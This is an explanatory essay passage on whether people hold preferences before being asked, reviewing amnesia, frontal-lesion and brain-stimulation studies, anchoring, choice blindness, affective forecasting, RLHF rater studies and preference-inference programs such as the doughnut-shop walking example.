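A brain region could be active whenever Maya compares two flats without contributing anything to the comparison. To find out whether evaluation depends on the region, researchers study people who have lost it, or briefly disrupt it in healthy volunteers. If people still evaluate options normally, evaluation doesn't depend on that region, but if they evaluate them badly, the region probably contributes something, though it may not be the judgement itself. For example, someone who lost their sight would choose badly between pictures of food because they couldn't see them, even if their preferences hadn't changed.

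Strokes, tumours and accidents rarely destroy exactly one region, and few people have damage in the region being studied, so some studies have only a handful of patients. Many patients have also had years to learn other ways of doing things. Researchers seldom know how a patient made choices before the damage, so they compare patients with other people.

### Choosing for a future one can't imagine

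A man known as K.C. had a motorcycle accident at 30 that left him unable to recall any event from his life in detail. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. didn't know, and described his mind as "blank". If people decide whether to wait for money by imagining what they will do with it, his choices about future rewards should have been unusual, though theorists disagreed about how. Some thought that imagining the future keeps people from taking immediate rewards, and others that it makes the wait feel worse.

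*Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues, 2012) found that K.C. discounted future rewards about as steeply and as consistently as healthy people, even though he could not imagine any personal use for the money or explain why he had chosen to wait.

Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, reports similar results for K.C. and five other people with amnesia, which makes it less likely that one man was an exception. They chose between hypothetical sums, such as $50 now or $100 in a year. The immediate offer went up if they chose to wait and down if they didn't. After six choices, the next offer in the series was a good estimate of what $100 in a year was worth to them now. Kwan repeated this for delays from a week to ten years and combined the estimates into a patience score.

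The table gives each person's percentile compared with healthy people. The first column of scores is based on how many details they gave when describing imagined future events, and the last is based on how much more patient they became when prompted to imagine a future event before choosing.

| Person | Detail of imagined events | Patience for $100 | Effect of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | Below 1st | 50th | 5th |
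| D.G. | Below 1st | 37th–39th | 73rd–75th |
| S.N. | 2nd | 25th–27th | 27th–30th |
| D.A. | 4th–5th | 79th–81st | 18th |
| B.L. | 7th–8th | 50th | 88th–90th |
| L.D. | 18th–19th | 27th–30th | 30th–32nd |

All six patience scores are within the normal range. When Kwan asked the participants how they had decided, D.A. said he had estimated inflation and interest rates, drawing on his former profession. Four of the others mentioned a "gut feeling". K.C. supposed he would put the money in the bank.

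Some subtler features of choice also seem to survive. Many people would take a sure £3,000 over an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000, although the second choice is just the first with both chances divided by four. One explanation is that people imagine how much they would regret gambling away a sure thing. But in *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*, Craver, Cova and colleagues report that K.C. showed the usual pattern. People also discount future gains more steeply than future losses, supposedly because they expect losses to hurt more. Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024) found that this difference doesn't depend on the hippocampus, in *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*.

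K.C.'s normal percentile doesn't show that the accident left his patience unchanged, because nobody had measured his patience beforehand. He was also an adult when he lost his memory, so he may have formed his attitude to money years earlier, partly by imagining what he could do with it, and kept that attitude after he lost the ability to imagine such things. Money is also unusually easy to value without picturing anything. K.C. knew that $100 was better than $50, but this kind of general knowledge would help much less in deciding whether to move to Lisbon.

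Evidence from other illnesses suggests the opposite. The 2026 editorial *Exploring future thinking processes in intertemporal choice and delay discounting* describes a review in which people with Alzheimer's disease, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder had trouble imagining specific future events and discounted delayed rewards more steeply. But these conditions affect much more than imagination. Someone with depression may choose a smaller, immediate reward because they expect little from the future, however clearly they picture it.

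### When a prompt changes the choice

Two laboratories have reported different results on whether people with amnesia become more patient when they are prompted to think about the future. Most of Kwan's participants did, including D.G., who was one of the two worst at imagining events. Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie report in *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus* (2015) that similar prompts in their own laboratory changed the choices of healthy people but not those of people with amnesia.

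The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. Kwan's participants thought about their own plans, which they could look up in their diaries, and S.N.'s mother supplied some of his. Palombo and colleagues asked people to imagine invented events, such as spending $54 at a bar a month from now. A patient who can't picture his granddaughter's birthday party still knows that he has a granddaughter and would like to give her a present, so he might respond to the prompt without imagining the party.

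Palombo and colleagues also asked people to describe what they had imagined. The patients described specific events, but in very little detail. Healthy people who gave more sensory detail changed their choices more. Kwan's team hadn't collected such descriptions, so we can't tell what D.G. had in mind. One-step hypotheticals have the same problem, because two people could give the same answer to a prompt when one has pictured the outcome and the other has only considered some facts about it.

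### Planning after temporal-lobe surgery

The two-step task gives a different result. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019) tested 19 people who had had the front of one temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. On average, the surgery also removed more than half of the hippocampus on that side. The patients and 19 healthy people played a version of the task in which each spaceship usually flew to a particular one of two planets, where aliens sometimes gave rewards.

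The healthy people mixed planning and model-free learning fairly evenly, while the patients relied more on model-free learning (p = 0.043 for the difference between the groups). In a fuller analysis, the patients' model-free learning was stronger than the healthy group's. If surgery had only made the patients choose more randomly, both strategies should have looked weaker. Both groups won about the same number of rewards, because planning barely increases rewards in this task.

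Patients who had lost more of the right hippocampus planned less, even after Vikbladh and colleagues accounted for total lesion size. They found no such relationship on the left. But only ten patients had surgery on the right and nine on the left, and the operation also removes neighbouring regions, including the amygdala. Vikbladh and colleagues call the link to the hippocampus itself "emphatically tentative".

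Epilepsy may also have caused some of the damage before surgery. *Real-space navigation in patients with focal epilepsy* (2026) reports that people who had had epilepsy longer were worse at finding their way around a real environment, and that those with epilepsy in the right temporal lobe took fewer shortcuts. Navigation may use the same kind of map as planning. Among Vikbladh's healthy participants, those who were better at remembering where objects lay relative to the walls of a virtual arena also planned more, but this relationship was weaker in the patients.

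### Why the two results differ

K.C. had damage to the hippocampus on both sides but made normal choices about future money. Vikbladh's patients had surgery on one side and planned less than healthy people. If everyone judged outcomes by using the hippocampus to imagine them, K.C. should have had at least as much trouble as these patients did.

The tasks make different demands on memory. In the money task, the screen shows both amounts and the delay. In the two-step task, people have to remember which spaceship usually goes to which planet and how often each alien has paid out recently, and combine the two. K.C. struggled to learn about options in this way. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues report in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour* that he failed to develop a preference for the better decks in a card game whose payoffs players have to discover by trial and error. Memory may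 also explain why rats with hippocampal damage become less patient. Palombo and colleagues point out that rats have to learn about delays and rewards by experiencing them, while people in these studies read about them.

Bakkour and colleagues found that patients with hippocampal damage were slower and less consistent than healthy people when choosing between familiar snacks, which suggests that memory is important for more than newly learned facts.

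Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same patients the two-step task twice, once as usual and once with the 70/30 odds and each alien's current payout rate on the screen. If the patients planned normally with the display, surgery would have taken away information that a mental model needs but left them able to use it. If they still planned less, they would probably have trouble working through the steps.

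K.C.'s choices are hard to reconcile with the idea that having a preference always involves picturing a scene. He compared $50 now with $100 later and took the one he preferred. Imagining a scene is therefore one way to form a preference, and someone who can no longer do it may still have others. We can't tell from his choices whether he used a very sparse mental model, containing only an amount and a date, or followed a rule he had learned long before.

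### Choices that go round in a circle

Damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, where researchers often find value signals, seems to affect more directly how people compare options. If Anna picks painting A over B, B over C and C over A, her choices are inconsistent. In 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that people with this damage made more inconsistent choices of this kind than healthy people did. In 2011 Nathalie Camille and colleagues also found more inconsistency, and concluded that the damage disrupts people's ability to choose what they value most.

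But a cycle can arise in two ways. Anna might reliably prefer C to A, in which case her preferences are circular. Or she might prefer A to C only slightly and sometimes change her mind. If she picks the painting she ranks higher on average 90% of the time in every pair, three separate choices will form a cycle 9% of the time. If she does so only 60% of the time, they will form a cycle 24% of the time, although her average ranking is the same.

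Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tried to separate the two explanations by asking people to make the same choices 15 times. They assumed that a person follows some consistent ranking on every choice but may switch between rankings. This puts a limit on how often the person can choose each option:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

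If Anna picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 10% of the time, the total is 1.7 and she breaks the rule. If all three figures are 60%, the total is 0.6 and she satisfies it.

Yu and colleagues tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, ten with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe, and 20 healthy people on choices between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. None of those with ventromedial damage significantly broke the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, in any category, whereas healthy people did so in five of their 60 tests. In a separate set of choices, about 10% of the ventromedial group's choices were circular, compared with 6% of the healthy group's. A model of their choices and reaction times suggested that the ventromedial group's judgements were also more variable. Yu and colleagues conclude that the damage makes preferences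 unstable but not circular.

The evidence for instability is stronger than the evidence against circular preferences, because unstable choices pass the test for circular preferences more easily. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and pass. Someone with a weak circular preference, who picked A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each, would also pass, with a score of 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. The patients weren't choosing at random, since they chose some items much more often than others, but the test could have missed a weak circular preference.

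The instability might come from which information patients consider. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports that in the four-in-a-row game described earlier, patients with this damage looked less far ahead and tended to overlook relevant information. They did no worse than others on the two-step task, but the healthy group showed no planning there either, so the task could not have revealed a planning impairment. Vaidya and Fellows (2020) argue in *Under construction* that the region matters for judging options with many features. If a patient notices a painting's colours on one occasion and its subject on another, their ranking could change even though their tastes haven't.

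Yu and colleagues also raise the possibility that healthy people are consistent partly because they remember their earlier choices. If so, the stability of someone's answers is weaker evidence of an underlying preference than it seems.

Damage can also change what people choose, not just how consistently they choose it. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 patients with damage to this region chose between resting and making a physical effort to earn a reward for themselves or for another person. They were less willing than healthy people to work for the other person, and they used less force when they did. Yet patients whose damage was towards the side of the region were more generous than patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The region therefore does more than provide a steady readout of preferences held in the rest of the brain.

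Damage does not always make choices worse. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) studied people who learned which of two options was more likely to win and then bet on it. Healthy people's bets depended partly on the size of their previous bet, which was irrelevant. People with medial prefrontal damage showed less of this bias. A decoder that reads activity in this area may therefore pick up biases along with value.

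### Disrupting a healthy brain

Stimulation avoids some of the problems of studying patients. Researchers can hold a magnetic coil against a volunteer's head to disrupt brain activity temporarily, then compare the volunteer's choices with and without the disruption. The brain has no time to reorganise. But the magnetic pulses don't reach far below the surface, so to affect the orbitofrontal cortex researchers stimulate a spot closer to the skull that is connected to it. This disrupts a network, so they can't be sure which part of it is responsible for any effect.

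In 2020 James Howard and colleagues used this method on an orbitofrontal network. Volunteers then had trouble making choices based on an outcome's current value, the ability that outcome devaluation tests.

*Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions* (Wang, Howard and colleagues, 2020) used a procedure called sensory preconditioning to study choices based on inferred outcomes. A volunteer might learn that a circle comes before a square, without any reward, and later that the square comes before food. Because the circle has never come before food, the volunteer can expect food after it only by connecting the two facts. Stimulation disrupted choices based on these inferred outcomes but not choices based on outcomes people had experienced.

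This suggests that the volunteers still wanted the food, since they could choose it when they had direct experience to rely on. An observer who saw only their choices about the circle might have concluded that they no longer wanted the food.

Stimulation could interfere with people's knowledge of what each option leads to, or with their judgement of what that outcome is worth now. Anna may choose badly because she has lost track of which cup contains tea, even though her preferences are intact. She may also choose badly because she can't take account of the three cups she has already drunk, which is a failure of evaluation. In *Distinct contributions of anterior and posterior orbitofrontal cortex to outcome-guided behavior*, Liu, Porter and colleagues (2025) tested whether the front and back of the outer orbitofrontal cortex handle these two functions separately.

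Even a correct evaluation can affect behavior only if it reaches the parts of the brain that control action. In *Chemogenetic Disconnection between the Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Rostromedial Caudate Nucleus*, Oyama, Hori and colleagues (2022) interrupted communication between the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the striatum in two monkeys, using a drug that acts only on specially modified neurons. This disrupted the monkeys' ability to adjust their actions to a reward's value. In principle, a monkey in this condition could judge a reward correctly but fail to act on that judgment.

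## Elicitation studies: does asking create the preference?

The simplest way to find out what Maya thinks of a flat is to ask her. A one-step hypothetical does this with as little prompting as possible, but her answer reveals an existing preference only if the prompt didn't create it. Psychologists have tested for this by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two questions, and checking whether people's answers change too.

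### The order of the reasons

People who have just been given a mug typically want at least twice as much money for it as other people would pay for one. The usual explanation is that losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases. In 2007 Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed a different explanation, called query theory, in which people work out what a thing is worth by asking themselves questions such as "why would I keep the mug?" and "why would I rather have the money?" Answering one question makes it harder to think of answers to the next, so whichever question comes first produces more reasons.

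Johnson and colleagues asked people to list their reasons as they thought of them, and gave each list a score:

score = 2 × (m − k) / n

Here k is the median position of the reasons for having the mug, m is the median position of the reasons for having the money, and n is the number of reasons. Someone who lists two reasons for the mug and then two for the money has a k of 1.5 and an m of 3.5, so the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1. The opposite order scores −1. Owners averaged 0.62 and the others 0.26, so both groups tended to think of the mug first, but the tendency was stronger among owners.

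The researchers then told people which reasons to list first. When owners began with the money and the others began with the mug, the price gap disappeared. Changing the order also produced a similar gap among people who didn't own a mug. In *Choice by value encoding and value construction*, Willemsen, Böckenholt and Johnson traced how people searched for information and compared options. They likewise concluded that part of the aversion to losses arises during the comparison.

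Suppose a researcher asks Anna whether she would give up her garden for a shorter commute, and asks Ben whether he would accept a longer commute to get a garden. Both questions cover the same two outcomes, but Anna will probably first consider the benefits of her garden, and Ben the benefits of his short commute. They may give different answers even if they have the same tastes.

This is a fairly mild challenge to one-step hypotheticals, because the reasons are people's own and a short prompt brings only some of them to mind, much as Maya compared flats without thinking of noise.

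### A price from a social security number

An anchor is a number that people consider before they give one of their own. It can be completely arbitrary, as in an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, in dollars, and then named the most they would pay. Some could end up actually buying a product, under rules that made it best to answer honestly.

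The table gives the average highest price for four of the products, with the students divided into fifths by those two digits.

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
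| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest numbers would pay more for a trackball than those with the lowest numbers would pay for a keyboard. But over 95% of the students priced the keyboard above the trackball, and the highly rated wine above the other wine.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student's digits are 25, and she would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Her ranges don't determine whether she would pay $25 for the average bottle, but she has to answer, and for whatever reason she says yes. To be consistent, she must price both bottles at $25 or more, and the rare one higher. Her prices will look as if they came from settled tastes, although they depend on an answer that could have been different.

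A second experiment addressed the possibility that the students just didn't know enough about keyboards. In it, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second tone, so they knew exactly what they were pricing. One group considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and another whether they would do so for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths. On average, the 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents, the 50-cent group for 60 cents, and people who had seen no anchor for 44 cents.

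Other economists have found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that anchors had very little influence on the prices people gave for common goods and none on those for lotteries. The size of the effect is therefore in doubt, and the threefold differences in the table may be unusually large.

Anchors moved the prices a great deal but mostly did not change their order. The prices can therefore still help show which of two things a person prefers, but they are less useful for comparing the strength of preferences, since they could partly reflect whatever number the person saw first.

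Even the order of people's prices is weaker evidence of taste than it appears. Someone could price a rare wine above an average one because rare wines cost more in shops, without knowing which they would rather drink.

### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm reported that after people choose between two things they like about equally, they rate the one they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower. Psychologists usually explained this as a way of reducing the discomfort of having turned down something good. If they were right, a prompt that made someone choose would change the preference it was supposed to measure.

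For 50 years, researchers replicated Brehm's result using the same basic method. Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this method would produce the result even if nobody's preferences changed.

One of their examples is an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had rated equally, then between the one they had rejected and a third with the same rating. They took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time. Children who had received the first sticker without choosing it took the corresponding sticker 53% of the time. It looks as if rejecting a sticker made children like it less.

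But the child probably had slight preferences that her ratings didn't capture. There are six ways to rank three fruits, and three of them put the apple above the banana: apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana and cherry–apple–banana. The cherry ranks above the banana in two of those three. Children with stable preferences would therefore choose the banana over the cherry about 33% of the time, which is close to the observed rate.

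The same thing happens with rankings. If John ranks one painting seventh and another ninth, and then chooses the ninth, his first ranking probably understated how much he liked it. When he ranks the paintings again, the one he chose will tend to move up, even if choosing it didn't change how much he likes it.

Chen and Risen tested this by having 80 people rank 15 art prints twice. Before the second ranking, half of them chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth. The other half made this choice after the second ranking. In the first group, the chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places on the rejected one between the two rankings. In the second group it gained 1.75 places, although these people hadn't chosen yet. The difference between the groups could easily have been chance.

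A second study, with 100 people who expected to take home the print they chose, found gains of 1.94 places for those who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards (p = 0.06). About half the movement could therefore have been a real effect of choosing.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem behind the criticism was incorrect as stated, although part of it could be saved. The practical warning still stands, and researchers have since designed experiments that avoid the problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of these experiments, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations and no sign of publication bias. The uncertain difference in Chen and Risen's second study was about 0.38 standard deviations,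 close to this average, so it was probably real, but 100 people were too few to establish it.

Choosing doesn't change every preference. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports an online experiment in which people first chose between a money lottery and a second one that was plainly better or plainly worse. The second lottery was assigned at random, so the experimenters in effect decided whether each participant chose or rejected the first. Participants then chose between the first lottery and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. They picked the first lottery about equally often whether they had earlier chosen or rejected it.

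The two findings are compatible. The lottery experiment gave people an easy first choice between exactly described prizes, whereas experiments in Brehm's tradition involve hard choices between things like paintings. Most one-step hypotheticals will be more like the choices between paintings. If Maya faces a hard choice between a garden and a short commute, answering will probably strengthen her preference for the one she picks.

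### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face that the participant had rejected.

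When the face they had chosen was swapped for another, participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, they explained their choice as if they had picked the new face, and some mentioned details that only the new face had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

The trick shows that a fluent explanation of a choice is poor evidence of the comparison behind it. If a researcher asks Maya why she prefers the first flat and she says "the light", she may be describing the flat in front of her rather than the thought that decided her preference. The trick doesn't show that people had no preference when they pointed at a face, because they may have made a real comparison and forgotten it within seconds.

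What people believe they chose also matters. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe experiments in which researchers used tricks of this kind, or a computer that secretly picked at random, and participants afterwards rated their supposed choices more highly. Chen and Risen's criticism doesn't apply here, because the participants' own preferences didn't determine which item they believed they had chosen. But Alós-Ferrer and Granic object that participants were usually rating faces or names of holiday destinations with nothing at stake, and that people's answers to such questions may be easy to sway.

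### Preferences from pressing a button

In the snack experiments described earlier, pressing a button at the sound of a tone was enough to change what people chose, without any reasons, numbers or earlier choices. Schonberg and Katz review this research, which they call cue-approach training, in *A Neural Pathway for Nonreinforced Preference Change* (2020). The effect has appeared with several kinds of items and cues, and can last for months. The experimenters don't reward the button press, though Schonberg and Katz point out that people might find pressing in time rewarding in itself.

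Some studies suggest that asking people about their preferences changes those preferences by shifting attention. In other experiments, researchers controlled how long people looked at each item. Looking longer made people favour appealing items more and unappealing items less, as if attention multiplied each item's value. Suppose Anna values one cake at 4 and another at 4.5, and dwelling on a cake multiplies its value by 1.25. If she dwells only on the first, its value rises to 5 and she prefers it. If she dwelt on a cake she valued at −4, its value would fall to −5.

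Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of imagined outcomes. If it is, a prompt that describes the garden in three sentences and the commute in one could change the answer without saying anything false or omitting anything important.

This is the most serious challenge so far, because the training gives people no new reason to prefer the snack. Under query theory, both of a mug owner's prices at least rest on things they really like about mugs or money. A preference that comes from pressing a button at the right moment reflects nothing about the snack, but it may last as long as any other preference.

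### Are imagined outcomes judged accurately?

A preference that exists before anyone asks about it may still rest on a wrong prediction. In a 2007 article in *Science*, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued that people predict how they will feel about a future event by imagining it and noticing how that makes them feel. Predicting feelings, called affective forecasting, is close to what model-based evaluation means for personal decisions.

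Gilbert and Wilson listed four errors people make when they imagine a future event to predict how they will feel about it. They draw on atypical memories, such as their best or worst holiday. They include the event's main features but leave out minor ones that would also affect them. They imagine its first moments but not the months afterwards, when they will have got used to it. And they imagine it from their present circumstances, like someone who shops for the week while hungry. As a result, they often expect events to affect them more strongly, and for longer, than they do.

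Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of this error comes from the questions. Researchers had often asked people how they would feel if an event happened, and later asked how they felt in general. Suppose Anna predicts that her happiness will be 3 out of 10 if her candidate loses an election. A week after the loss, she rates her general happiness at 6 because she has had a good week at work. The researcher records an error of 3 points. But Anna may have been predicting how she would feel about the election, and if asked about that, she might still say 3. Levine and colleagues found that people predicted the intensity of their feelings about an event much better than earlier studies had suggested.

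Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias was "alive and well" and that Levine's group had overlooked a large body of evidence against their claim. The two sides disagreed less about duration, since Levine's group accepted that people may overestimate how long a feeling lasts. The ambiguity Levine's group found is still a good reason to distrust any single figure for the size of the error. It also means Anna's forecast might be accurate about her feelings when she thinks of the election but misleading about her life as a whole.

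Errors of this kind don't always change which outcome a person prefers. If Maya expects the garden to bring her 8 points of happiness and the short commute 6, and she overestimates both by a third, the true figures are 6 and 4.5, so the garden would still make her happier. But if she gets used to the garden and never to the traffic, the garden might end up at 3 and the short commute at 6. Her preference for the garden was real at the time, but acting on it would make her less happy than choosing the short commute.

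### Questions written to suit an algorithm

The people who ask the questions are often trying to train an AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a system's outputs, and a program infers a reward function from their answers by assuming how those answers depend on reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to answer in the way the program assumes.

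Participants watched pairs of short clips in which a vehicle drove around a grid. Each move was worth −1 point, a coin 1, and reaching the goal 50. Because the researchers had taught participants these rewards beforehand, they knew what participants were supposed to want.

Suppose the goal is six moves away. In one clip the vehicle makes three moves straight towards it. In the other it makes three moves in the opposite direction and collects two coins.

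| | Points in the clip | Best possible points afterwards | Total | Shortfall from the best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −3 | 47 | 44 | 0 |
| Away, with two coins | −1 | 41 | 40 | 4 |

Someone who judges by the points in the clip prefers the second one, while someone who judges by the shortfall, which the researchers call regret, prefers the first. A program that assumes the wrong rule could infer that people care a lot about coins and very little about the goal.

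When the screen displayed one of these two quantities next to each clip, people's answers moved towards the matching rule, even though the researchers had not told them to use it. Training people to calculate one of the quantities had the same effect. When people switched to a new game with different rewards, the training still shifted them towards counting points, but not towards regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired them out.

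The mildest change was to the wording. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no clear difference. In a version of the game that included chance, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people significantly towards a rule the researchers hadn't been aiming for. The wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, so the exact pattern may not replicate.

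Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this changes how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is plausible here, because the rewards were fixed and the participants knew them. But the experiment can't show that people outside the laboratory have a fixed reward function that their answers express. The different answers are also consistent with each other, since one path can have better immediate outcomes than another but reflect worse decisions. In the researchers' example, winning the lottery is better than losing, but buying the ticket is still a mistake. A program could therefore learn from both answers if each were labeled with the question it answered.

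People may also adjust their answers to suit how they think those answers will be used. The paper cites experiments in which participants who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have. Such an answer expresses a preference about the system, but the program would treat it as a preference about the clips.

### No preference, or a variable answer?

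These findings may mean that people often have no preference before the question and make one up from whatever is in their minds at the time. They could also mean that people have a stable disposition but their answers depend on both that disposition and the prompt, so a different prompt can change the answer without changing the disposition.

Both readings predict that answers will change with the wording, so another study showing this can't distinguish between them. It would help to ask the same people about the same things in different ways, weeks apart, so that they had mostly forgotten their earlier answers. Suppose Anna would pay £10 for a keyboard after a low anchor and £20 after a high one, and Ben would pay £20 and £40. If Ben always offered more than Anna when both saw the same anchor, and the anchor had a similar effect each time, a stable disposition would be the better explanation.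 If their order changed from one occasion to the next and only the anchor predicted their prices, there would be little reason to think either had a price in mind beforehand.

The evidence is mixed. In the experiment with social security numbers, the correlation between the digits and the prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, depending on the product, so the digits accounted for 10% to 27% of the variance in price. The rest might reflect lasting differences in taste or income, or just noise, and one session isn't enough to tell which.

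Rankings look more stable. In Chen and Risen's first study, the people who ranked the prints twice before choosing produced very similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.86. But the two rankings were only minutes apart, and some people must have remembered where they had put particular prints.

Close decisions look less stable. In the second ranking, nine of the 40 people reversed the order of the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, and eight of those nine then chose in line with it. Chen and Risen argue that the first ranking still helped to predict choices once they had taken the second into account, as it should if both were imperfect measures of one fixed preference. The nine reversals make this doubtful, because if the two rankings had been equally good evidence of a fixed preference, the first should probably have matched more than one of the nine choices. Some preferences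 seem to have drifted, or people seem to have stuck to their latest answer. But nine people are too few to settle it, and some of the reversals may have been large enough to outweigh the original gap of two places.

Some reversals fit the second reading well. Ariely and colleagues describe a study in which people judged two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who saw the candidates separately rated the first more highly, while people who saw them side by side preferred the second. Both groups probably cared about jobs, but couldn't tell whether 1,000 was a lot without another number to compare it with. The side-by-side answer therefore seems the better guide to what they wanted, because the comparison helped them judge the job figures. Social security numbers gave people no such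 help, so there is no similar reason to trust the answer that followed one number over the answer that followed another.

So whether asking creates the preference probably depends on what is being asked. People seem to have stable preferences between familiar things that differ clearly, but they may have no preference about exact prices or near ties until someone asks. Imagined futures such as a move to Lisbon are unfamiliar, have many features and don't come with a price, so they are more like the second group. Someone might still have a settled dislike of hot weather that shows up in every answer about Lisbon.

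### Contradictory answers as information

Armstrong expects that one-step hypotheticals will sometimes reveal a preference and sometimes force people to produce one. He responds to the worry about contradictions by arguing that the answers won't be random and that the way they vary is informative.

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone at different times and in different words what they would pay for a small violin. The prices average about 5.5, but they depend on the time of day and on whether the question mentions that the violin is handmade. Nobody could collect all these prices, because the person's attitude to the violin would change after one or two questions. But an observer who had watched the person value many other things could learn how the time of day and the word "handmade" affect their valuations, and use this to interpret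 a single answer.

Suppose Anna offers £8 for a handmade violin one evening, and she usually offers £1 more in the evening and £2 more for anything called handmade. Subtracting both gives £5. This correction accounts for much of what research on query theory and anchoring has found, provided that the effects are regular enough to learn. Contradictory answers to differently worded questions are also useful, because the difference between them shows how much the wording matters to her.

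The subtraction assumes that the extra £2 is a distortion. If Anna loves handmade things, the £2 is part of what she wants, and the correct figure is £7. Armstrong sees this problem and would consult her meta-preferences, her preferences about her own preferences, such as whether she wants to be someone who pays more for craftsmanship. But an observer would have to ask about these too, and people have probably thought less about their meta-preferences than about violins.

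Answers can also be predictable without revealing a preference. The students' prices tended to rise with their social security numbers, so a program could learn this tendency and guess somewhat better what the next student would pay, but it would have learned how anchors affect prices. The program could then subtract the anchor's effect from a student's price and get a number, but if the student had no price in mind before the question, that number would not measure an earlier preference.

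Another objection, from one of Armstrong's readers, is that people usually trust an opinion more after thinking about it longer, whereas Armstrong treats the first answer as clean and later answers as tainted. More time to think would help Maya if her first answer left out the nightclub, but it would do harm if she spent it finding reasons for whatever she had said first. The experiments on choice suggest that people do some of this too. An observer who saw only that her answer had become firmer could not tell which had happened.

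## Using this evidence in value learning

Most programs that infer what people want assume that people usually pick the best option and make mistakes at random. This assumption leaves out much of what psychologists have learned about planning, habit and imagination. Some researchers have built better models of human decision-making into their programs, and others have added data such as the time each choice took or the brain activity recorded during it.

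### A walk past the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and time bias together from the path they walk through a small grid of streets to find a meal. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop, and she turns in there and eats.

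If Alice had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch of the same shop. If she wanted the café, she failed to reach it. Evans and colleagues explain her walk with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + k × d) of its full worth.

Suppose k is 1 and each meal has two effects, one when Alice arrives and another a step later. The later effect is regret for the doughnuts and satisfaction for the café. The numbers below are invented.

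| Place to eat | Effect on arrival | Effect a step later | Worth to Alice at the start | Worth one step from the doughnut shop on her route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop, 4 steps away | 10 | −6 | 1.00 | (behind her) |
| Doughnut shop on the café route, 5 steps away | 10 | −6 | 0.81 | 3.00 |
| Café, 7 steps away | 4 | 8 | 1.39 | 2.60 |

At the start, the café is worth 4/8 + 8/9 = 1.39, more than either doughnut shop, so Alice sets off towards it. When she is one step from the doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth 10/2 − 6/3 = 3 and the café, still three steps away, is worth 2.6, so she goes in for doughnuts.

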